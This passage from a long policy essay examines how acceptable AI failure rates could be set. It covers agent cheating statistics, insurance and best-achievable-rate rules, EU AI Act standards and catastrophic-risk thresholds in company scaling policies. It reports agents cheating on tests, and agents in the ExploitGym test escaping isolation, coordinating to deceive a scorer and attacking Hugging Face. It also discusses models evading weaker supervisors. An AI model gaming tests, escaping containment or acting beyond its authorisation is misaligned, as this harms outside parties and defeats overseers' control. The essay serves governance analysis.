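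The tracker helps people choose between models. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as rarely as GPT-6.2 Sol or about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

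A ranking can't show which rate is tolerable. If every model had cheated a tenth as often, the order would be the same, but the worst rate would be 6.3% instead of 62.8%. A model could also rank first while cheating in most runs, as long as the others cheated more. Gray Swan sets no pass mark for cheating.

To choose a limit, a buyer would need to know how much harm each kind of cheating does and how often the agent's real work encourages cheating as Gray Swan's scenarios do. If every job encouraged it as much as those scenarios, an agent that does 10,000 jobs a day and cheats at a rate of 0.8% would cheat 80 times a day. The number would probably be much lower in routine work. Eighty deleted files would be a serious problem, while the same number of careless summaries might be a nuisance. The models' ranking also depends on the hazard, since Google's models did well against prompt injection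 and worse on cheating.

Cheating is one failure for which someone could still create a human baseline. Gray Swan or a customer could give the same scenarios to experienced engineers and count how many delete the other team's file. The result would show whether 0.8% is better or worse than what employers already tolerate from people, though it wouldn't settle how much cheating is tolerable.

### How a cheating rate depends on the count

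Other researchers have reported very different cheating rates, partly because they use different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) covers 22 models and 23 cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. When the models had no special instructions, 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one well-known set of exercises and in 3.4% of successful runs.

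In Kouremetis's results, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so dishonest passes were 37% of all passes but only about 15% of all runs. The 37% is the relevant figure for someone deciding how far to trust a pass. Someone who runs agents and worries about how they will behave needs a count of every run in which an agent tried to cheat, including those in which it failed.

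In the same study, telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that they would fail if they did, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under instructions of this kind. A company could therefore cut the average rate by changing its instructions, but would have to check that the change worked for its own model.

Detection of cheating by AI agents is also imperfect. Britain's AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the exercise or breaks an explicit rule. The institute uses another AI model to search the records for cheating, and treats the results as lower bounds because the search may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported, but warns that its figures are detections by its current tool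 and not an absolute claim about any model.

The British institute also warned, according to The Decoder, that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant. A more capable agent may find methods that are harder to detect and have worse effects. A regulator who allowed cheating in 1% of runs today might therefore need to lower the limit substantially next year to keep the harm the same.

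User reports give some idea of how severe agent failures are, but not how often they happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, sorted by software into categories of harm. It rates 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, and 1,468 as having done no real damage. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a clumsy edit. Calculating a failure rate from the 121 severe complaints would also require the number of tasks agents completed over the same period, which is unknown.

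### A failure that nobody had counted

During a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later.

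OpenAI had no earlier failure rate from which it could have predicted an attack on an outside company. Counts of wrong answers, or even of successful cheating inside a test, don't measure how often such attacks happen. A long record of tests without one would have been somewhat reassuring, but only if later tests resembled the earlier ones, which they don't when a more capable model is given a new task.

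The failures are also hard to count. This could be one incident, 1,200 rule-breaking agents, or some number of attacks on Hugging Face's systems. If the agents influenced each other through their messages, they were not 1,200 independent trials. A count of incidents, with a measure of the damage each one did, is probably the most useful for Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

The following month, a British evaluation found that agents running on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, treats this as part of a growing problem of control. After two such cases, testers know what kind of failure to look for, but they can't calculate its rate because the number of comparable tests is unknown.

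In September OpenAI rightly added a warning to its safety report on a later model, GPT-6 Astra, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". For a failure of this kind, a limit on how often it happens is less useful than a barrier that contains it, such as a test computer with no physical connection to the internet.

### Governments, certifiers and insurers

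Government institutes have done more to measure agents' failures than to limit them. NIST and the British institute count cases of cheating, but without a stated maximum. Several governments have also jointly tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and Britain the work on cybersecurity. One exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. AI models judged the agents' behaviour first, and then people did. The main aim was to learn how to run such tests. It is sensible to do this before setting a limit, since a limit is of little use until different testers can get the same result from the same agent.

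A private certificate, such as AIUC-1 for agents, could turn test results into a pass or a fail before any government does so, but a pass can quickly go out of date. If a certifier had required attacks to succeed less than 2% of the time in November 2025, Opus 4.5 would have passed at 1.4%, and its customers might have kept relying on the certificate while newer attacks succeeded about one time in six. A certifier would have to repeat the test with new attacks and withdraw certificates from agents that no longer pass. It would also have a reason to be lenient if the companies it tests pay its fees and can choose another certifier.

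Insurers price a familiar risk by multiplying how often losses happen by how much they cost, then adding an amount for expenses, profit and the chance of higher losses than expected. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The expected annual loss per customer would be $5,890 if one customer in 1,000 had such a breach each year, and $294,500 if one in 20 did.

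Without a history of claims, an insurer can't tell which of these is closer to the truth. It can borrow figures from ordinary data breaches, ask experts to work through possible accidents, or use test results such as attack rates. It can then limit its exposure by charging more, capping the payout, or making the customer pay the first part of any loss. As claims come in, it can adjust the price. But if the price is high, careful companies may go without insurance, leaving the insurer with the customers most likely to claim.

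A more serious difficulty is that many customers may suffer a loss at once. Take 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, costing $59 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all customers use the same model and a new attack works on either all of them or none, the average cost is the same, but in one year out of 100 the insurer will face 1,000 claims, costing $5.9 billion. This helps explain why some insurers exclude AI from their policies, even where the expected loss per customer is modest.

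An insurance premium can serve as a rough limit on failure. If an agent saves a company $50,000 a year and the company has to pay the full expected cost of breaches, the agent stops being worthwhile once it causes more than about one average breach in 118 years. Unlike most of the numbers in this section, this limit has a clear derivation. But it counts only the costs that fall on the company or its insurer. If an agent leaks the private messages of people who never find out or can't afford to sue, the leak hardly affects the premium. The premium is therefore a better guide to the failure rate a business can afford than to the rate the people exposed should have to tolerate.

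### Whether the best achievable rate is good enough

A regulator could require every agent to match the best rate that any company has reached. Companies couldn't call this impossible, because a competitor would already have done it, and the limit would tighten as defences improved. This approach suits problems that may never be fully solved, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may be one. HSE reasoned similarly about new nuclear stations when it adopted a benchmark partly because designers could broadly achieve it.

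The argument assumes that the best available agent is safe enough to use. In August 2025, the best overall attack success rate Anthropic could report for its browser agent was 11.2%. Willison replied that nobody should release an agent at that rate, however hard it was to do better. Anthropic's conduct partly supports him. It went ahead with a trial but held back the general release because the remaining rate was too high, so it did not treat the best achievable rate as sufficient for general release.

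The best achievable rate also depends on how much usefulness a company is willing to give up. An agent that never reads outside material can't encounter hidden instructions in it, but it also can't browse the web. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but often failed when it had a full graphical interface. A company can also make an agent safer by asking the user to approve every action, but this makes the agent much less useful. Identifying the best achievable rate therefore requires deciding how useful the agent must remain, which involves the same weighing of benefit and harm that the rule was meant to avoid.

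A rule that sets the limit at the lowest achievable attack success rate could loosen as the danger grows. If attackers found a technique that defeated every current defence, that rate would rise, and a regulator following the rule would have to accept it, even though the people whose emails could be stolen would have no new reason to tolerate it.

It makes more sense to set a fixed limit and also require the best achievable rate below it, as the British nuclear scheme does. The limit would be based on the harm. Suppose a regulator decided that an agent with access to a user's email should be hijacked no more than once per million tasks. If one task in 10,000 exposes the agent to an attack, the limit would allow up to 1% of those attacks to succeed. If one task in 100 does, it would allow only 0.01%, and the 0.3% that Anthropic measured for Fable 5 would be 30 times too high.

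To use this method, a regulator would need companies to report how often their agents are attacked in real use. It would also need to set stricter limits for agents that can do more damage, such as those that can move money. A company that couldn't meet the stricter limit could still release an agent that reads bank statements but can't make payments.

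## The EU AI Act: "acceptable" risk without a number

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to keep the risks of some AI systems at an acceptable level but gives no figure for that level. Its detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The rest are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside check under EU law, as many medical devices do. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

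### Two adjectives instead of a number

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", control the risks it can't eliminate, and inform the organisations that use the system. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, must then be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and in total.

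The duty to judge the total risk is useful because small risks add up. If a system has 20 hazards, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming a given person in a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 500. But like the nuclear goals, the duty covers only one system at a time. Five employers could each use hiring software judged acceptable and all wrongly reject the same applicant.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of answers that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Act uses the word more broadly, to mean how well a system does the job its provider designed it for.

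### Who does the judging

Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, but the provider must do so first. In most cases, the provider may certify its own system if it keeps extensive technical documentation. For some systems, an independent assessment body must also check the provider's work before the product goes on sale. Once it is on sale, national market authorities monitor compliance and can impose fines of up to €15 million. A provider could challenge their decision in court, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no case law on what level of accuracy is appropriate.

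Standards committees influence all of these judgements. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies from 34 countries, to write technical standards for the Act. If the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Companies remain responsible for meeting the law itself and may comply in another way, but few will want to prove their case from scratch if they can follow a recognised standard.

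### What the draft standards contain

The draft standard on risk, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its introduction leaves providers to evaluate whether the residual risks are acceptable. The draft regulates how a company chooses its limit, with separate procedures for individual risks and for the total risk. One annex covers the evidence behind the criteria, and another covers interference with fundamental rights, where counting injuries would be of little help.

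The draft was still unfinished in late 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, took public comments on it until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date.

The accuracy standard is further behind. In February 2026 the committee was about to send the Commission a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run. The committee has since given accuracy its own standard. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as a project that began on 4 August and has no draft yet. According to the short description in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will provide requirements and guidance that are "not specific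 to any particular sector". A standard that covers both cancer detection and exam marking is unlikely to contain a maximum error rate for either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics, but to leave the hardest choices to providers.

The Act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but the same researchers found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

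One standard, on quality management (how a provider organises and checks its work), is finished. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the standard's listing in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026.

Late standards are one reason the high-risk duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers cited the delay in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for systems on the list of sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives the first group's original deadline as 2 August 2026. If the risk standard appears on schedule, providers in that group will have about eight months to apply it.

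### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Choosing a metric involves a value judgement, though it may look like a technical task that a company can leave to its engineers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show this using software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The figures below are invented to illustrate their point. Each detector examines the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom have melanoma.

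| Detector | Missed melanomas | False alarms | Correct answers | Share of melanomas found | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 290 | 97% | 90% | 24% |
| B | 60 | 240 | 97% | 40% | 14% |
| C | 5 | 1,290 | 87% | 95% | 7% |
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0% | No alarms |

Detectors A and B are equally accurate, but B misses six times as many melanomas. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is more accurate than either, because melanoma is rare. C finds the largest share of melanomas and A's alarms are correct most often, so each of the three metrics ranks a different program first.

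Most people would prefer A to B, since missing a cancer is worse than sending someone to an unnecessary appointment. Choosing between A and C is harder. C finds five more melanomas but raises 1,000 more false alarms, so it is better only for someone who thinks one missed melanoma is worse than 200 false alarms. A developer can build such a ratio into the metric, but as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, this assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which many people would dispute.

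The provider then has to set a minimum level of performance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software replacing a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists. If the software only adds to what a family doctor already does, a lower level may be enough. When comparing it with dermatologists, the provider must also choose between the average one and the best one. For an entirely new procedure, the provider has to decide directly which harms are acceptable, which the researchers consider more difficult.

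An overall score can also hide poor performance on one group. If Detector A found 89 of 95 melanomas on light skin but only one of five on dark skin, its overall rate would still be 90%. The Act partly deals with this by requiring providers to document accuracy for particular groups. But five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, so the provider also has to decide how many patients from each group to include in its tests.

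### Whether standards committees should decide

The first argument for delegation is that legislators lack the expertise to write test methods for every kind of AI system, and a law full of technical detail would soon be out of date. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, also argued in 2024 that standards rest on agreement among many stakeholders, and noted that the Commission had asked for measures to help small companies and civil society take part.

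Supporters can add that no single number could fit every use, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agree that uniform thresholds can't work across the Act's high-risk systems. This is a good argument against a single error rate in the Act, but not against separate limits for each use. The FDA, for example, has accepted different performance goals for retinal software and breast cancer prediction.

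Critics object to who writes the standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the work was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It had earlier told the group that the department in charge held no documents showing which organisations the experts work for, so outsiders can't easily check the claim of dominance.

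At a January 2026 event, trade union representatives complained that only "professional" standard-setters could afford to take part (slides from CEN and CENELEC, 2026). The 34 national bodies hold the votes, and the unions don't have enough experts to send one to each. The unions have a formal right to give an opinion, but they described it as having "limited teeth".

The public can't follow the work closely either. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but it has not decided whether the same applies to papers from the drafting stage. On 27 November, Anjinho asked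 the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The committee faces some checks. The national bodies voted down the first draft of the quality management standard, which drew 1,288 comments. The Commission reviews each standard before listing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. But the Commission says it can't interfere with technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a draft that passes the public enquiry. Comments from that enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so critics who are outvoted have little influence on the first version.

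The draft on risk weakens part of the critics' case, because the committee has declined to choose an acceptable level. This fits an observation by the legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, that European standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions. Each company, rather than a committee of industry experts, will therefore decide how many missed melanomas are acceptable for its own product. This is harder to defend, because a committee at least has members with different interests. The committee's membership still matters, because the committee determines how much evidence a company must produce.

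Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would require providers to test their systems and report the information others need to make the moral choices themselves. A hospital could then choose between detectors A and C based on its patients' wishes and its dermatologists' workload. This would help hospitals, but it would do much less for a job applicant, who can't choose which software an employer uses.

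### What a court could check

A court can check whether a provider set criteria, tested the system and kept records, but it would find it much harder to decide whether the criteria were strict enough. Suppose a provider declares that missing 60% of melanomas is acceptable, then tests detector B honestly and documents everything. A market authority could argue that the risk is unacceptable, but neither the Act nor the draft standard contains a figure it could cite.

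During the negotiations over the Act, proposed amendments would have made reasonableness, costs and benefits part of judging whether a risk is acceptable. A court could then have asked whether a careful provider would accept the risk, given the system's benefits and the cost of making it safer. The final text of Article 9's rule on residual risk mentions neither reasonableness nor cost. Read literally, the duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible could require any design change that works, even one so expensive that no clinic could afford the product.

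*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* addresses this by linking "acceptable" risk to precaution, proportionality and the British duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". This reading is sensible because it would let a court weigh a system's benefits, but providers can't rely on it until a court adopts it.

### What a provider without a baseline would write

An app might invite the general public to photograph their moles every month. Doctors have never examined everyone's moles that often, so the provider has no existing failure rate to compare with the app's. Under the draft standard, providers are to consider the "state of the art", defined as generally accepted good practice, but there may not be any yet for a new kind of product.

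In its file, the provider would have to describe the app's purpose and foreseeable misuse, such as a user ignoring a changing mole because the app cleared it. The provider would also have to list and justify the metrics and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. Under the draft standard, it would add its criteria for acceptable risk and its test results.

Justifying the limit would be the hardest part, and the best available comparison is with having no app. Suppose a million people use it and 1,000 of them have melanoma, of whom 400 would have gone to a doctor anyway. If everyone trusts the app, detector A would find 540 of the 600 cancers that people would otherwise have missed, and would wrongly reassure 40 of the 400 people who would have sought help. Detector B, which finds 40% of melanomas, would find 240 extra cancers and wrongly reassure 240 people, so it would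 do about as much harm as good even before counting false alarms.

This calculation gives the provider a minimum, but not a tolerable failure rate. Detector A would also send about 29,000 healthy people to a dermatologist. The provider would have to explain why 540 earlier diagnoses justify 40 delayed ones and those appointments, and say whether clinics could handle the extra patients. A survey of potential users, like the FDA's on weight-loss devices, could support its explanation.

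If the app counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, an independent body would read this argument before the app went on sale. The provider of a hiring tool can usually do its own assessment, so the first outsider to read the tool's file may be a market authority investigating after the tool has rejected people.

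## Catastrophic risk from frontier models: proposed limits on probability

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models deal partly with catastrophic risks. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, might help terrorists make a biological weapon or criminals shut down a power grid. Some researchers also fear that a future model could escape its developers' control and kill a great many people, or everyone.

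None of these events has happened, so there is no observed failure rate, and estimates of their probability differ widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed such fears as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

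Most of the people at risk are third parties, including people who have never used AI. Unlike a patient offered an implant, they can't decline the risk when someone else releases a dangerous model. A regulator also can't rely on a cautious roll-out, as Utah does with acne prescriptions, because that method depends on learning from early failures, and the first failure of a frontier model might be catastrophic.

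### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold is a stated maximum probability of a harm, sometimes combined with its severity. For example, a regulator might rule that no model may add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $10 billion. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach this threshold.

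Testers can check a model's abilities by giving it tasks, but they can't check the probability of a disaster this way, because it also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Yet the disaster is what people fear, and a threshold based on ability alone may be far too strict or far too lax. For example, a model that knows a lot about viruses may be harmless if nobody dangerous can use it.

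In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds so that each makes up for the other's weakness. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then model how an AI capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high. The company would rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions.

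Suppose, for example, that a regulator decides no model may add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. If about ten groups a year seriously attempt one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 10,000. A developer could release a more capable model, which would raise each group's chance by 1 in 100 without safeguards, only if its safeguards stopped at least 99 groups in 100 from getting useful help.

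If 100 groups are trying instead of ten, the limits on the model are ten times too high. A developer is unlikely to know how many groups there are. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on would-be attackers. They found that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and ignored how likely that was.

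They also call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set risk thresholds, although they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. Regulators have more legitimacy because a company has no authority to accept a chance of disaster on behalf of people who get nothing from its product. National regulators have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a pandemic that began with an American model would kill people in countries whose voters have no say over American rules.

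### The numbers on offer

Most regulators seem to have chosen their limits by copying another industry or country, according to Koessler and colleagues. Copying gives a fairly consistent answer for the risk to one person, because many regulators use a limit of about one in a million a year. It gives almost no guidance for disasters, because an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any number within a wide range. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly chance of 1 in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels required 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

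Applying aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to software requires deciding what counts as an hour. If a model counts as one system that runs all year, the limit allows about one catastrophe every 114,000 years. But if a million copies run around the clock and each copy's hours count separately, it allows almost nine a year.

The American nuclear objective for prompt deaths is 5 in 10 million a year for an average close neighbour. It avoids that problem because it limits a person's yearly risk. But a frontier model could endanger everyone on Earth. For about 8 billion people, the same limit would permit an average of 4,000 deaths a year, or a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million that everyone dies at once. Few people would call that chance negligible, even though each person's risk is tiny.

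Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a much lower number. He wants developers to show that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems, which he fears could end in human extinction, is no more than 1 in 100 million. He justified the figure by comparing it with the requirements for nuclear reactors. It is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit on large early releases of radiation, but that is reasonable if the worst case is so much worse. At this rate, an event that killed everyone would cause an average of 80 deaths a year. To demonstrate the rate by testing alone, a developer would need about 300 million years without a failure. Russell would also have to say whether the limit applies to each developer, because ten developers who each just met it would together run a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 million.

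Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked companies to calculate the chance that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, and to do so before anyone argues about the limit. In 2025 he and three students named this chance the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered during the Second World War whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million.

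Tegmark and his students estimated the Compton constant at more than 90% if developers relied on a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. They based this on simple games between a supervising model and a model trying to get past it. When the skill gap between the models was one at which the weaker of two ordinary players would lose about ten games in eleven, supervision worked about half the time in the most favourable game and less than a tenth of the time in the least favourable. The games are useful evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap widens, but weak evidence for a probability of catastrophe, because a real developer could use other safeguards and a real model may not try to escape.

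The historical example is also disputed. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, later wrote that their calculations had shown ignition to be impossible, and rejected the story of a small but acceptable chance. If he was right, nobody accepted a risk of three in a million, and the physicists instead ruled out the disaster using well-understood laws, which AI developers can't yet do.

Opinion polls don't supply a limit either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Read literally, "proven safe" means zero risk, which no test can establish. People might answer differently if the question included a benefit in return for the risk, as the FDA's survey on weight-loss devices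 did.

### How far the estimate moves the answer

A regulator could compare expected harm with expected benefit instead of copying a limit. Suppose a new model would save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but would also raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of additional deaths per year is the increase in that chance multiplied by a million.

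| Added yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths per year | Balance after 5,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 4,999 saved |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 4,900 saved |
| 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 lost |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 95,000 lost |

Releasing the model does more good than harm only if it adds less than a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe. Two experts who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about release, because one who estimates the added chance at 1 in 10,000 would advise it and one who estimates 1 in 100 would advise against it.

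Averaging the estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the most pessimistic one dominates the result, as in Strigini's example of the unsure assessor. A 10% probability that the chance is 1 in 10 adds about 10,000 expected deaths a year on its own. Whether to release the model then depends on whether that possibility should be given a weight of 10% or 1%, and there are no past attacks of this kind from which to estimate the weight.

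The calculation also treats a life saved as cancelling a life lost, although the patients who benefit and the people who die in the attack may live on different continents. For extinction, someone would have to decide how much to value the people who would otherwise have been born. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators simplified a similar problem. The regulators estimated aviation's benefits to society from company revenues, calculated the benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. This would work badly for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than its developer earns from it.

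### What the experts agree on

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts how much they agreed with 98 statements about limits for advanced AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results. Answers ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and these are some of the averages:

| Statement | Average |
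|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a limit | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

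The experts agreed much less about where a number should come from. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each got lukewarm support, averaging around 0.6. Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour averaged almost exactly zero, as did a strict rule forbidding companies to release a model above the risk threshold. Examining such a model more closely before release got strong support, averaging 1.49.

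Respondents from private companies slightly disagreed, on average, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the other respondents agreed. One reason may be that company respondents know from experience how hard the risks are to estimate. Another may be that their employers would have to obey the limits.

The survey is better evidence of what policy specialists think than of what society would accept. The researchers invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. They never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and acknowledged that their questions may have implied that thresholds were. They collected the answers in autumn 2024, before models had caused the outside break-ins that OpenAI and others have since disclosed.

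In February 2025 the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the discussion and includes a section titled "Beware the analogy". Some participants warned that frontier models are new, keep changing and have few past incidents to learn from. The models also have so many uses that it is difficult to list what could go wrong. Other participants replied that nuclear power was still new when people began discussing limits for it.

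The early history of American reactors partly supports this reply. But nuclear analysts could estimate a reactor's risk by combining the failure rates of its parts and operators, and nobody can yet do the same for a neural network. The reply is a good reason to start discussing a probability limit for AI, but it doesn't show that anyone could check whether a model meets that limit.

### What the companies commit to

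Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or in other ways, and the largest developers have chosen abilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The second covers models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third covers models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, such as training their successors. The fourth covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

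Some of these definitions are quite precise. For example, "competitive" means within a factor of five of the researchers' cost. But once a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The thresholds give no figure for "significantly", so a developer who considers an added probability of 1 in 1,000 insignificant and one whose limit is 1 in a million could both claim to comply.

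Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that it says quantify the risk from its models (Anthropic, 2026). These could eventually provide the estimates needed for a risk threshold. For now, the company uses them to explain whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, so it still judges for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

In February 2026, Anthropic also stopped promising to keep its own risk acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. It now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do, and commits to the stricter measures only if it is confident that other relevant developers are taking them too. It argues that if a careful company stopped development while careless ones continued, the latter would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

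The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues worked, is more sympathetic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. But it also notes that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account, and raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

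Anthropic is right that no single company can keep the world's total risk below a limit. A company could still limit how much it adds to that total, but competition makes this amount hard to define. Suppose a rival's model has already raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, and a similar new model would raise it to 2.1%. The new model would add only 0.1 percentage points to the current risk, even though the two models together would more than double the risk in a world without AI. Koessler and colleagues warned that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

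The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of model capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI can relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

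The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Like OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's thresholds, DeepMind's framework doesn't state a maximum probability of catastrophe.

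### Severity without probability in the law

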